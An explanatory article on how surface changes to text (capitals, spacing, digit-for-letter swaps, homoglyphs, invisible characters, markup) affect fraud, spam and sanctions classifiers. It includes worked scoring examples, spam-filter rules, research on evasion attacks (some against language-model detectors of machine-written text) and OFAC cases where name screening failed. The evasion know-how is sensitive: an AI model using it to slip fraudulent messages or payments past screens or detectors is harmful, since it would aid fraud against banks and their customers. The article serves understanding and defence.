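# How capitalisation, spacing and character changes affect text classifiers used in fraud screening

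## What do fraud screens read, and what counts as a surface change?

A fraud screen is software that a bank, shop, email provider or marketplace uses to decide whether to allow a payment, order, account application or message, block it, or send it to a person for review. Much of the data is numeric, such as an amount or the age of an account, but a good part is text. Many different strings of characters can look the same, or nearly the same, to a reader. A surface change is an edit to case, spacing, punctuation, characters or markup that leaves the meaning clear to a human reader. For example, "Invoice 204" and "INVOICE 204" differ by a surface change. A text classifier is software that assigns a text to a category, such as fraud or not fraud. It may treat the two strings alike or differently, depending on how its developers built it.

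Fraud screening uses text from several sources. Email and telephone companies screen the wording of messages. Banks screen names and addresses when they open an account and again when money moves. The *Sanctions Screening Guidance* from the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, lists the parties to a payment, bank names, ships, cities and ports among the commonly screened fields, along with free text such as the payment reference or stated purpose. In *Why fraud prevention without Natural Language Processing is missing a trick*, Sadeghieh and Tocilins-Ruberts (2022), who both work for Ravelin, a company that sells fraud-detection software, describe the item names, product descriptions and delivery notes held by online shops as fraud signals. Insurance claim forms usually have a box in which the customer describes the loss.

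### Four kinds of screen

Keyword rules are the simplest kind of fraud screen. A person lists words or patterns, and the software flags any item that contains one. These rules are easy to explain and audit, but a rule that looks for exactly "refund" will miss "REFUND" unless the software normalises the text first. Normalisation converts different written forms of the same text to one standard form. Case folding is the type of normalisation that removes the difference between capital and small letters.

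Name matching compares a name with those on a watchlist, or with the name a bank holds for an account. It can require identical strings or use fuzzy matching, which measures how similar two names are. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers American sanctions, offers a public search tool that uses fuzzy matching. According to OFAC's *How does Sanctions List Search work?* (2021), the tool applies fuzzy logic only to the name field, combining character and string matching with matching by sound. The other fields use plain character matching.

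Developers build trained classifiers by collecting past items labelled "fraud" or "honest" and running a program that finds which features of a text point to each label. Older classifiers mostly counted words, while many newer ones are neural networks that first split the text into tokens (words, parts of words, characters or bytes). Sadeghieh and Tocilins-Ruberts describe a design in which one model turns each text field into numbers, and a second model weighs those numbers together with data on the customer's identity, orders, payment, location and network.

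An operator can use a general-purpose large language model without training it on the operator's own cases, by writing an instruction in ordinary language, such as to judge whether a message looks like a scam. A similar commercial product is iPiD Match, which runs on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, according to the trade press article *iPiD launches AI name matching solution for payee verification* in The Paypers. However, it matches payee names and does not judge whole messages.

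Many working systems mix these kinds. In research on attacks against spam filters, Blaine Nelson notes that the trained part of SpamAssassin is only one component of its broader strategy.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most screens compute a score and compare it with a threshold. Ravelin's score runs from 1 to 100, with higher numbers indicating a higher probability of fraud. In name matching, the score measures similarity instead. In OFAC's *Sanctions List Search Tool*, a minimum score of 100 returns only names that exactly match the characters entered, while a minimum of 50 returns every name the tool rates as at least 50% similar. OpenSanctions, a provider of sanctions data, gives a default threshold of 0.7 in *Tuning the matching algorithm*. A screen with two thresholds has a middle band for doubtful cases. SpamBayes, the filter in Nelson's research, for example, labels a message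 as spam, legitimate or unsure.

A false negative is a fraud that the screen passes, and a false positive is an honest item that it flags. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, note that lowering a filter's threshold tends to block more spam but also more legitimate email. To compare two filters fairly, they set both to flag 10% of legitimate mail and counted how much spam each one missed. A detection rate means little without the matching false positive rate, because any screen can catch all fraud by flagging everything.

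Whether a surface change matters also depends on the screen's threshold. Suppose a screen blocks every message that scores 60 or more, and capital letters lower a message's score by 20 points. A fraudulent message that scored 95 would still be blocked at 75, but one that scored 65 would drop to 45 and get through.

Whether a changed letter causes a false negative or a false positive depends on what the screen compares. Sanctions screening raises an alarm when a name is very similar to one on the list, so a changed letter can hide a listed person and produce a false negative. Before a payer authorises a transfer, European Union rules require the payer's bank to ask the payee's bank whether the name and account number belong together. The reply is a match, a close match, no match, or a notice that the check was not possible. Low similarity triggers a warning in this check, so the same changed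 letter produces a false positive by flagging an honest payment.

### Kinds of surface change

Only some of these changes are visible. Software stores text as numbers, and the Unicode standard gives each character a number called a code point, usually written in the form U+0061 (the Latin small "a"). A homoglyph looks like another character but has a different code point, and an invisible character is a code point that software processes but screens normally do not show.

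| Kind of change | Harmless example |
|---|---|
| Case | "Green Street" becomes "GREEN STREET" |
| Spacing | "Green Street" becomes "GreenStreet" |
| Punctuation | "O'Brien" becomes "OBrien" |
| Digit-for-letter substitution | "hello" becomes "h3llo" |
| Homoglyph | The Cyrillic "a" (U+0430) replaces the Latin "a" (U+0061) in "garden"; the word looks the same |
| Invisible character | A zero-width space (U+200B) stands between "book" and "shop"; the reader sees "bookshop" |
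| Markup inside a word | The source code of an email has an empty bold tag between "book" and "shop"; the reader again sees "bookshop" |

Research catalogues list similar changes but group them differently. *perturber* (2026), a software service that applies meaning-preserving changes to text, offers upper case, title case, spaces around punctuation, digits for letters, zero-width spaces and typing errors, among others. It also offers a control character that makes many programs display the text backwards, which is a doubtful example of a change that keeps the meaning clear. *WaveDetect* (2026), a study of software that detects machine-written text, groups flipped capitals, homoglyphs and zero-width spaces with spelling and character-level attacks, but lists extra spaces with synonyms and paraphrase. Extra spaces belong with the surface changes because they leave every word as it was. The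 term "homoglyph" is also used loosely. *DECEIVE-AFC* (2026), which tests automated fact-checkers, gives the replacement of "n" by "ñ" as its example, although an attentive reader can see that change. Two experiments on "homoglyphs" may therefore have tested changes that differ considerably in how visible they are.

Paraphrase differs from a surface change because it changes the wording. "Your invoice is attached" and "Please find the bill enclosed" share no words, so cleaning up characters cannot turn one into the other. Nicknames present a similar problem. *IBAN Name check initiative* (2023), a European Central Bank presentation on payee checks, includes "Bob" for "Robert" in a list of close matches. A screen needs a table of nicknames to connect those two, but only case folding to match "ROBERT" with "Robert".

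### Honest variation and deliberate evasion

Evasion means altering an input so that a working classifier gives the answer the sender wants. In *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023) distinguish it from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the model's training data. They consider poisoning difficult in fraud detection because outsiders can seldom reach that data and would have to inject a large number of transactions to shift the model. Evasion needs no such access and exploits the existing model's false negatives.

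Most surface changes come from people who are not trying to evade anything. The Euro Banking Association's *A match made in heaven?* (2025), a note by payment practitioners from 20 institutions, gives "ABC Ltd" against "ABC Limited" as an example of a minor mismatch that can get a payment rejected. Length limits cause other changes. The rules for payee checks allow 140 characters for a name, but the rules for the credit transfer allow only 70, so software may cut a long company name short. Payers also make typing errors, which the *DECEIVE-AFC* experiments imitate by swapping neighbouring letters within words. A classifier cannot distinguish a deliberate swap from an accidental one from the string alone.

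Honest people make some of these changes more often than others. Capitals, missing accents and stray spaces are common, and developers of name checks plan for them. Oracle's *Identifier Preparation* describes one of the company's sanctions-screening products, which standardises accented characters, removes apostrophes, tidies spaces and converts names to upper case. A Cyrillic letter in the middle of an otherwise Latin word is harder to explain as an accident. But even invisible characters have innocent uses. Microsoft (2026) reported on a phishing campaign that put invisible "tag" characters inside words. Microsoft's first detection rule also flagged ordinary messages with the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which Unicode builds from the same characters.

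Visible errors are even weaker evidence of intent. Sadeghieh and Tocilins-Ruberts list typos and short sentences among the signs of a fraudulent seller, but honest sellers in a hurry also write that way.

### Why evidence from spam, phishing and sanctions bears on fraud

Published evidence on surface changes comes from several related fields, each only partly similar to fraud screening. Spam, which is unwanted bulk email and often plain advertising, has the longest public record of senders altering text to get past filters. Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006) already described manipulating HTML to hide telltale words as an established spammers' trick. Spam shows what happens when senders adapt, but a spammer can still profit when filters block most of a mailing, which may not be true for someone with one stolen account to empty.

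A phishing message is itself a step in a fraud, because it impersonates a trusted sender to obtain passwords or money. It has to stay readable because the victim must believe it. Microsoft's *Trend spotting email techniques* (2021) reported campaigns in which attackers broke up keywords with invisible characters. Such evidence shows that criminals use surface changes in live traffic, but it is less informative about payment screening, where text is one input among many. Lunghi and colleagues note that payment-fraud models usually work on features that combine many past transactions. Changing a letter does not alter those transactions, so a surface change that defeats the text component of such a screen may leave the final decision the same.

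Sanctions screening looks for dealings with people, companies and places that governments have restricted, whether or not anyone is being cheated. It is relevant here because it relies so heavily on text. The Wolfsberg Group defines it as the comparison of one string of text against another, and according to OpenSanctions' *More than a Technical Problem* (2025), a name might be the only available clue. A bank can be liable for a prohibited payment it did not intend to make, so banks have reason to tolerate many false positives. Even so, the Wolfsberg Group concedes that screening can never detect every risk, because a string can change in so many ways and still convey the same meaning. Results on names apply fairly directly to the name fields of a fraud screen, but hardly at all to the body of an email.

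### Origins of the research

The systematic study of the problem began with spam. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, started from the observation that standard filters worked well at first and then lost ground as spammers inserted innocent words and broke up suspicious ones with punctuation. They named fraud detection as one of several fields with the same arms race. Their proposal was to treat classification as a game between two players. The classifier earns utility for correct decisions and loses it for errors. The adversary may change a malicious item *x* into *x′* at a cost *W*(*x*, *x′*), and gains Δ*U* if the classifier then passes it. A rational adversary looks for the cheapest change that brings the item below the threshold and makes it only if

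*W*(*x*, *x′*) < Δ*U*.

The cost *W* includes damage to the message's purpose, since a spammer gains nothing from an email too garbled to sell anything. Surface changes are attractive because the reader, by definition, still understands the text, so *W* stays small. Dalvi and colleagues then computed the best classifier against an adversary who plays this way, and in their spam experiments it could greatly outperform one built on the assumption that nobody interferes.

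Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called it unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows the classifier completely. Their attacker can only submit items and see the verdicts. They proved that such an attacker can still do well against linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each feature and compare the total with a threshold. When features are either present or absent, as words are, and all changes count equally, the attacker needs only a manageable number of queries to find an item that passes with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

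In their companion study of spam filters, Lowd and Meek tested adding words typical of legitimate email, which is not a surface change. Without feedback from the filter, an attacker could get half of the blocked spam past either of two filters by adding 150 words or fewer. If the attacker could send test queries, 30 words were enough. Lowd and Meek trained both filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages from before May 2004.

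### Two measures of the effect

Experiments since then have mostly reported an attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified texts whose classification an attack changes. The attack may try many edits on each text and keep whichever one works. A flip rate is a narrower measure, the share of caught frauds that a screen misses after one fixed surface change, such as putting everything in capitals.

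Suppose a screen catches 80 of 100 fraudulent texts. When a tester converts all 100 to capitals, 20 of those 80 now pass, a flip rate of 25%. If an attacker can choose capitals, extra spaces or homoglyphs for each text, perhaps 36 of the 80 will pass with at least one of these changes, an attack success rate of 45%. Neither figure counts the 20 frauds the screen already missed, so a screen that misses many frauds can still have a low flip rate.

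*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports a case in which the two measures coincide. The test replaced characters with homoglyphs, at fixed rates, in texts that a detector of machine-written prose had caught every time. Replacing one character in five cut detection from 100% to 59%, so 41% of the texts escaped, and replacing more made no further difference. When one character in twenty was replaced, about 15 per text, 13% escaped.

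## Why can a capital letter or an extra space change a classifier's answer?

Software receives "free" and "FREE" as different strings because capital and small letters have separate code points ("f" is U+0066 and "F" is U+0046). A classifier treats them as different words unless case folding connects the two forms or the model has learned the connection from examples.

### From bytes to a verdict

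A hypothetical text message, "claim your FREE prize now", arrives as bytes (numbers from 0 to 255), which the software first decodes into characters. In UTF-8, the most common encoding, an unaccented Latin letter takes one byte, a Cyrillic letter two and a zero-width space three. Homoglyphs and invisible characters decode without an error because they are valid characters.

If the message is an HTML email, the software then removes the markup. If the sender has put an empty bold tag in the middle of "prize", deleting the tag restores the word, but replacing it with a space splits the word into "pri" and "ze".

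Normalisation comes next, if the developers included it. Case folding changes "FREE" to "free", and other rules may reduce repeated spaces to one, delete invisible characters or replace known homoglyphs. Unicode's own normalisation forms remove only some of these differences.

The software then splits the text into tokens and looks each one up in its vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens it can represent. A word-counting classifier counts the matches. A neural network replaces each token with a number called a token ID, then replaces each ID with a vector, a row of perhaps several hundred numbers learned in training. The model computes a score from the counts or vectors, and the screen compares it with its threshold.

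A surface change can affect a classifier's answer only if it is still present when the text is tokenised. If an earlier step removes it, the model receives the same input as it would from the clean text. Microsoft gives an example in its account of the phishing campaign that put invisible tag characters inside words. Placing one after "fun" in "funding" stops a keyword rule from matching the word. A tokeniser may split the altered word into "fun", an unexpected character and "ding", or into rare fragments. If normalisation deletes the character first, the tokeniser receives "funding".

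| Kind of change | Step that can undo it | What the model receives otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Normalisation, by case folding | A different word or different fragments |
| Extra space between words | Normalisation or tokenisation | Often the same words; some tokenisers add a token for the space |
| Space or punctuation inside a word | Normalisation, with a rule that rejoins words | Two or more fragments |
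| Missing space | Normalisation, with a rule that separates words | One long, unfamiliar string |
| Digit for letter | Normalisation, with a substitution table | An unknown word or fragments |
| Homoglyph | Normalisation, with a table of look-alikes | An unknown word or fragments |
| Invisible character | Normalisation, by deletion | Fragments around an odd character |
| Markup inside a word | Markup removal | Fragments, perhaps mixed with tag names |

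### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. The classifier is a logistic regression, one of the simplest trained models. It adds the weights of the words in the message to a fixed starting value, the bias:

*z* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

Each *x* is 1 if the word occurs and 0 if it does not. The model then converts the score *z* into a probability of fraud:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

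Suppose the bias is −3.0 and the weights are +1.2 for "claim", +2.0 for "free", +2.5 for "prize", +0.3 for "now" and zero for "your". The model is case-sensitive, and its vocabulary contains only the lower-case forms. The screen flags anything with a probability of 0.5 or more.

| Message | Sum | Score | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claim your free prize now | −3.0 + 1.2 + 2.0 + 2.5 + 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.95 | Caught |
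| claim your FREE prize now | −3.0 + 1.2 + 2.5 + 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.73 | Caught |
| claim your FREE pr1ze now | −3.0 + 1.2 + 0.3 | −1.5 | 0.18 | Missed |

An unknown word adds nothing to the score, as if the sender had left it out. Capitalising "free" lowers the score by 2.0 but the probability by only 0.22, because the logistic curve is nearly flat at its ends. Disguising "prize" as well lowers the score by another 2.5 and the probability by 0.55, because the score has now reached the steep middle of the curve. If the screen's threshold were 0.8, capitalising "free" would have been enough to get the message through.

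Changes to spacing can do more damage than changes to capitals in this model. If the sender writes "freeprize", the missing space removes two strong words, and the score falls from 3.0 to −1.5. Writing "fr ee" removes only one. A double space between two whole words changes nothing if the tokeniser treats any run of spaces as a single gap. *All You Need is "Love"* (2018), a study of hate-speech detectors, predicted for similar reasons that deleting spaces would hurt word-based models more than adding them. When all the spaces are deleted, the whole text becomes one token, and the verdict depends entirely on how the model treats that token.

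Capitals can also make a fraudulent message easier to catch than the same message in lowercase. Suppose the training data contained many fraudulent messages with the word "FREE" in capitals, and the model learnt a separate weight of +2.8 for the capitalised form. The message "claim your FREE prize now" then scores 3.8, which gives a probability of 0.98.

### Capitals as a fraud signal

Spam researchers were already measuring capitals in the 1990s. *Spambase* (1999), a dataset of 4,601 emails in the University of California, Irvine's public collection, describes each email by 57 numbers. Of these, 54 record how often particular words and characters occur, and the other three record the average, longest and total length of uninterrupted runs of capital letters. "CLAIM your FREE prize NOW" has runs of five, four and three capitals, so the three values are 4, 5 and 12. A classifier with these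 features can respond to capitals even if its word counts ignore case.

The open-source email filter SpamAssassin adds up points from many rules and compares the total with a threshold, which is 5.0 by default. In version 4.0.2, the header rules file, *20_head_tests.cf*, includes a rule for subject lines entirely in capitals. Another file, *20_meta_tests.cf*, has two rules for message bodies that are 50–75% and 75–100% upper case.

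Each of these rules has little effect alone. SpamAssassin's score file gives 0.5 points to a subject line in all capitals. The score for bodies in the highest band depends on whether the installation uses network checks and a Bayesian classifier, which learns from the words in past mail. Without the Bayesian classifier, the rule adds 1.480 points, or 1.189 if network checks are on. With the classifier, it adds only 0.001, whether or not network checks are on. An optimisation program produced these values from samples of mail, so capitals probably add almost no useful information once a filter has learnt the vocabulary of spam.

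SpamAssassin used to give capitals more weight. An early score file gave an all-capitals subject 1 point out of the 5 needed to mark an email as spam. A rule for "act now" in capitals was worth up to 2.399 points in an older file, SpamAssassin's *50 scores*, and is now worth 0.1. In rspamd, another open-source email filter, *subject_checks.lua* (2022) gives longer all-capitals subjects a larger penalty. A 20-character subject gets 1.5 points, and one of 40 characters or more gets the full 3.0. The two filters use different scales, so the 3.0 and SpamAssassin's 0.5 are not directly comparable.

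Spam filters can also treat odd spacing as a sign of spam. SpamAssassin has a rule for subject lines with a separator after each letter, which its developers call "gappy" text, though a match adds only 0.1 points to the message's spam score.

Rules on capitals also produce false positives. SpamAssassin's *user_prefs.template* says that speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean will almost certainly want to switch off the upper-case body rules. One cause is that ISO-2022-JP, an older Japanese encoding, represents Japanese characters with bytes that also stand for Latin letters and punctuation, so software that skips the decoding step can count capitals that nobody typed. SpamAssassin's body rules now make an exception for that encoding. A rule that treats capitals as shouting makes sense for email subjects but very little sense for payment data, because banks and companies often store names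 and references in capitals.

### Cased and uncased models

Developers often release a neural language model in two versions. An uncased model converts all input to small letters before it splits the text into tokens, and a cased model keeps the capitals. If two messages *x* and *x′* differ only in case, then lower(*x*) = lower(*x′*), and an uncased model *f* must give

*f*(lower(*x*)) = *f*(lower(*x′*)).

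If a model converts its input to lowercase first, case alone cannot change its output, regardless of its training. Some languages complicate this slightly. Germans usually write "Straße" in capitals as "STRASSE", which becomes "strasse" in lowercase and no longer matches the original. A separate rule that counts capitals in the original text can also change the fraud screen's decision, even when the model's output stays the same.

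Developers have to lowercase both the training text and the incoming text. *ner and pos when nothing is capitalized* (2019) examined software that finds names and labels parts of speech, tasks for which English capitals are a strong clue. It notes that a model trained on lower-case text would do worse on ordinary text unless that text was lowercased first. When both are lowercased, the model scores the same on the capitalised and uncapitalised versions of a test set.

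Lowercasing removes information, but the loss may be small. *Oldies but Goldies* (2025) classified Romanian texts by their character n-grams (short overlapping strings of characters), both in their original case and in lowercase. Accuracy averaged over the classes mostly differed by less than 0.02 between the two versions, and the largest gap, 0.031, favoured lowercase. This comparison measures how useful capitals are in their normal places, not what happens when a sender changes the case to evade a trained classifier.

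A cased model can learn that "Prize" and "prize" are related, because both appear in similar sentences. *To Case or Not to Case* (2026) examined this in BERT and DistilBERT, two widely used neural language models, in a search system that used them to expand queries into related vocabulary words. Capitalised tokens in the query led to lower-case output words more often than to capitalised ones. The models had therefore learnt to connect the two forms, but they may still treat them differently.

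Capitals seem to carry a meaning of their own in large language models. *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) measured attention, the weights that set how strongly each token influences the processing of the others. Qwen2.5-7B, a language model from Alibaba, was given test questions with the correct answer in capitals and everything else in lowercase. The share of attention on the answer rose by 2.05 percentage points and accuracy by 1.85. Alternating uppercase and lowercase letters within the answer drew even more attention to it, but accuracy fell by up to 2.88 points.

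The gain in accuracy is somewhat suspect because capitals that mark the right answer give the model a hint. The attention result is less open to that objection. It suggests that capitalising a word like "prize" could make a cased model give it more weight, though Dillitzer and colleagues did not test fraud messages.

### How tokenisers break up altered words

Older neural classifiers, like the logistic example, used a dictionary of whole words. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (2018) describes an attack that exploits this design. Because the dictionary is finite, changing one or two characters often turns an important word into an unknown one.

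Most current models use subword tokenisers, which keep common words whole and divide rare ones into pieces. Developers build the vocabulary of pieces from a large collection of text. In byte-pair encoding (BPE), according to *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on LLM Tokenizers* (2026), the program repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols until the vocabulary reaches its planned size. It then applies the same joins to new text. *How Different Tokenization Algorithms Impact LLMs and Transformer Models* (2025) explains that WordPiece, which BERT uses, splits a new word by looking for the longest match in its vocabulary. A third method, Unigram, assigns probabilities to pieces and chooses a likely way to divide the text.

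Suppose an invented WordPiece vocabulary contains "prize", "pr", "ze" and every individual letter and digit. The word "prize" becomes one token. For "pr1ze", the longest match from the left is "pr", then "1", then "ze". "PRIZE" splits into five single letters because the vocabulary has no string of capitals longer than one letter. Pieces like "pr" also occur in "price", "project" and many other harmless words, so they provide little evidence of fraud until the model combines them.

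Real tokenisers behave in much the same way. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) shows how Google's Gemma-2 tokeniser splits "This is a string, or is it?" before and after some of its letters are capitalised. Not counting a marker that opens every input, the sentence grows from 9 tokens to 13, and the word "string" goes from one token to three. Only the tokens for "a", "or", the comma and the question mark appear in both versions.

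Homoglyphs have a similar effect. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* reports that they hid machine-written text from its detector, and proposes that they do this by turning common tokens into rare or unknown ones that the detector's statistics do not cover. The detector used RoBERTa, whose tokeniser can represent any character as bytes, so the new tokens were probably rare rather than unknown.

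The detector's scores also show that a neural network need not respond as smoothly as the logistic example. At every rate of substitution, the average score almost equalled the share of texts still caught. It was 0.868 when the detector caught 87% of texts and 0.590 when it caught 59%. This suggests that most texts either kept a score near 1 or dropped close to 0. If so, a high score on the clean text does little to stop the detector from missing the altered version.

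### Models that read characters or bytes

A character-level model takes each character as a token. It receives "pr1ze" as five characters, four of them the same as in "prize", and can learn that the two strings are similar. How similar they appear depends on the length of the character sequences the model compares. The word "prize" contains four overlapping pairs, "pr", "ri", "iz" and "ze", and "pr1ze" shares two of them. The two strings share no overlapping triples, because every triple includes the middle character.

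Character-level models handle spaces better. *All You Need is "Love"* argues that such a model loses only the information in the space itself when a space is added or removed, since all the letters remain in the same order. Developers can even delete every space from both the training text and the incoming text. But if a character-level model keeps case, "FREE" and "free" share no characters, so it has to learn the link between each capital and its small letter.

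Byte-level models read the encoded bytes instead of characters. A byte has only 256 possible values, so these models can represent any input, whereas a character-level model may have no entry for an unusual symbol. A byte-level model can still miss a disguised letter, because byte values don't indicate which letters look alike. For example, the Latin "a" is the single byte 61 in hexadecimal, while the Cyrillic "a" is the pair D0 B0. Byte-level models also process longer sequences, which takes more computing time.

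Many large language models, including the Qwen models that Dillitzer and colleagues tested, use byte-level BPE, a tokenisation method that starts from bytes and joins those that often appear together into longer tokens. It can represent anything a sender types, but it still breaks unusual spellings into fragments.

### Why clean training text leaves altered words unfamiliar

A model learns about a token only from texts that contain it. Logistic regression makes this easy to see. For each training message, a standard method adjusts the weight of every word by

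Δ*w* = *η*(*y* − *p*)*x*,

where *η* is a small step size, *y* is 1 for a fraud and 0 for an honest message, *p* is the model's current estimate, and *x* says whether the word occurs. If "pr1ze" never occurs in the training messages, *x* is always 0 and the weight never moves from its starting value, normally zero. The model may have seen ten thousand frauds about prizes, and none of them teaches it anything about "pr1ze".

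Subword models face this problem twice, first in the tokeniser and then in the model. The tokeniser's vocabulary is built from ordinary text, and *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) explains that BPE gives a string its own token only if the string occurs often enough in that text. An odd spelling rarely does, so the tokeniser splits it into fragments. The model then has to interpret a sequence of fragments that was rare in its training data.

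Capital letters alone can make a language model perform worse. *UniCase* (2020) compared a conventional language model with one that stores case separately from the words, using a set of English language-understanding tasks. Their scores differed substantially only when the texts were all in capitals, where the conventional model scored 5.88 points lower. *UniCase* attributes the gap to upper-case words being split into many pieces and to the scarcity of upper-case text in the training data. It lists invoices, forms and business documents, which fraud screens also read, as places where the gap could matter.

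Neural models can partly compensate for an altered word because they read each word in context. If "prize" is disguised, the model can still use "claim", "free", "now" and the order of the words. Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, trained an uncased DistilBERT model on 4,459 text messages labelled as spam or legitimate. They then altered a small set of spam messages by replacing letters with digits, inserting extra spaces and adding a harmless closing phrase. Most of the spam probabilities they show stayed high, and no message went from caught to missed. These few messages cannot establish how often such changes work, but they show that a classifier can still catch spam after a word is altered.

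The character substitutions had the opposite effect on one of Hummel and colleagues' spam messages. The model missed the original, giving it a spam probability near 0, but the probability rose to nearly 1 after the substitutions. When they normalised the altered text before classifying it, the model missed the message again. They do not explain the jump. One possibility is that spam in this collection often mixes letters and digits, as in the claim code "KL341" in one of its prize messages, and that the model learnt to treat such mixtures as a sign of spam.

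## Have formatting differences made real name checks fail?

Sanctions authorities have published several cases in which a screen missed a listed person or company because the name was written differently in two records. Name checks are especially vulnerable to this problem because a name field contains only a few words and may be the only field the screen uses. Apple's is the only published case that involves capital letters.

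### Apple and "SIS DOO"

SIS d.o.o., a Slovenian software company, signed an app development agreement with Apple in July 2008. The suffix "d.o.o." marks a limited liability company, like "Ltd" in Britain. On 24 February 2015 OFAC added SIS and its majority owner to its main sanctions list under a law against drug trafficking. According to OFAC's *Enforcement Information for November 25, 2019* (2019), Apple compared the new entries with the names of its app developers that same day and found no match. Apple later attributed this to its screening tool, which had failed to match the upper-case "SIS DOO" in Apple's records with "SIS d.o.o." on the list.

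Apple held two other pieces of information that could have exposed the link. The address it had for SIS matched the one OFAC had published. It also had the owner's full name, but it screened only people listed as developers and had listed the owner as an "account administrator".

Apple identified SIS in February 2017, two years after the listing, once it had improved its screening tool. By then SIS had transferred its apps to two other companies. Apple immediately stopped paying into the SIS account but kept paying one of the successor companies for several months. The failed match explains why Apple missed SIS in 2015, but not these later payments. In total, Apple made 47 payments for the blocked apps, some to SIS and some to its successors, and collected $1,152,868 from customers who downloaded them. It settled with OFAC for $466,912.

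Apple then reconfigured the tool to recognise variations in spelling and capitalisation and to allow for each country's business suffixes. It also began reviewing the tool's settings every year and extended screening to the people and banks that receive developers' money.

Apple blamed capital letters, but punctuation may have mattered just as much. OFAC also quotes the list entry as "SIS D.O.O." elsewhere in the same notice. If Apple's tool used that version, the two names differed only by three full stops, and ignoring case would not have produced a match. Apple's matching algorithm is not public, so outsiders cannot confirm the cause.

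### Measuring the difference between two names

Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is a common measure for fuzzy matching. It is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. Turning "SIS DOO" into "SIS d.o.o." takes six edits, three to change capitals to small letters and three to add full stops.

Software computes the distance by starting with short pieces of the two strings and extending them. Let *D*(*i*, *j*) be the distance between the first *i* characters of one string and the first *j* characters of the other. Reaching an empty string takes one deletion per character, so *D*(*i*, 0) = *i*, and likewise *D*(0, *j*) = *j*. Every other value is the smallest of three options:

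*D*(*i*, *j*) = min{ *D*(*i*−1, *j*) + 1, *D*(*i*, *j*−1) + 1, *D*(*i*−1, *j*−1) + *c* }

The first option deletes a character, the second inserts one, and the third pairs the two current characters. Pairing them adds *c* edits, where *c* is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they are not. A case-sensitive program counts one edit for changing "D" to "d", the same as for changing "D" to "X".

Dividing by the length of the longer string turns the distance *d* into a similarity between 0 and 1:

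similarity = 1 − *d* / (length of the longer string)

"SIS d.o.o." has ten characters, so six edits give a similarity of 0.40.

Oracle lists edit distance among the scoring methods of a screening product, along with Jaro–Winkler, which OFAC's public search tool also uses. Jaro–Winkler starts from *m*, the number of characters that the two strings share at nearby positions, and *t*, half the number of shared characters that appear in a different order. For strings of length *a* and *b*, the first step is

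*J* = (*m*/*a* + *m*/*b* + (*m* − *t*)/*m*) / 3.

The second step raises the score for names that begin alike. The final score is *J* + 0.1*k*(1 − *J*), where *k* is the number of identical characters at the start of both names, up to four. "SIS DOO" and "SIS d.o.o." share only their first four characters, including the space, so *J* is 0.66 and the final score is 0.79.

| Cleaning of both names | Edits | Edit similarity | Jaro–Winkler |
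|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| Case folding only | 3 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Full stops removed only | 3 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Both | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Thomson Reuters' *DPS Search Engine*, the documentation for a commercial screening product, reports that most customers set the match threshold at 80%. At 0.80, both measures miss the uncleaned pair, Jaro–Winkler by only 0.01. Case folding alone produces a match under Jaro–Winkler but not under edit similarity. If the list entry reads "SIS D.O.O.", case folding doesn't change the scores, which are 0.70 for edit similarity and 0.94 for Jaro–Winkler.

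Lowering the threshold to 0.40 would catch the uncleaned pair under edit similarity, but it would also produce many false positives. Any two companies with three-letter names followed by "DOO" score at least 0.57, because at most three of their seven characters differ. An unrelated "SOS DOO" scores 0.86 against "SIS DOO", more than twice the correct entry's score.

These formatting differences affect short names most. "Adriatic Software Services DOO", an invented company, also needs six edits to match the version ending in "d.o.o.", but its similarity is 0.82 because the longer string has 33 characters. A screen with a threshold of 0.80 would flag it even if the names weren't cleaned first. Comparing names word by word can also help, since "SIS" is identical in both records and only the suffix differs. In June 2026 OpenSanctions added an algorithm that imitates OFAC's search tool and compares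 individual words as well as whole names.

No threshold is right for every screen, and OFAC (2014) declined to recommend one for its own tool because each search has its own facts and users must judge their own risks. The tool's slider defaults to 100, so users must lower it to get fuzzy results. The same threshold can also return different names after a software update. In *What is the difference between the previous version of Sanctions List Search* (2021), OFAC explained that it had added a new algorithm to the tool in January 2021 and advised anyone who had tested the old version to repeat the tests.

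### Other names that screens missed

Hyphens caused a similar failure at JPMorgan Chase. From about 2007 to October 2013, the bank used a vendor's screening system that could not match customer names containing hyphens, initials, or extra middle or last names with similar or identical names on the sanctions list. Not all of these are formatting differences, since an added surname gives the software new information. According to OFAC's *Enforcement Information for October 5, 2018* (2018), the bank kept eight accounts for six listed customers and processed 85 transactions worth $46,127.04, although the customers' addresses and dates of birth also closely resembled the list entries. The bank had known of weaknesses in the system since September 2010. OFAC issued a formal finding of violation, which carries no fine.

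Deutsche Bank Trust Company Americas had set its payment filter so that only an exact match would trigger a manual review. OFAC (2020) found that in December 2015 it processed 61 payments to accounts at a listed Russian bank, even though each payment contained a name and address "almost identical" to the listed ones. OFAC did not specify the difference, so it is unclear whether it was a surface change. The payments also carried the Russian bank's identifier code, which Deutsche Bank had neglected to load into the filter. Deutsche Bank paid $425,600 to settle the matter.

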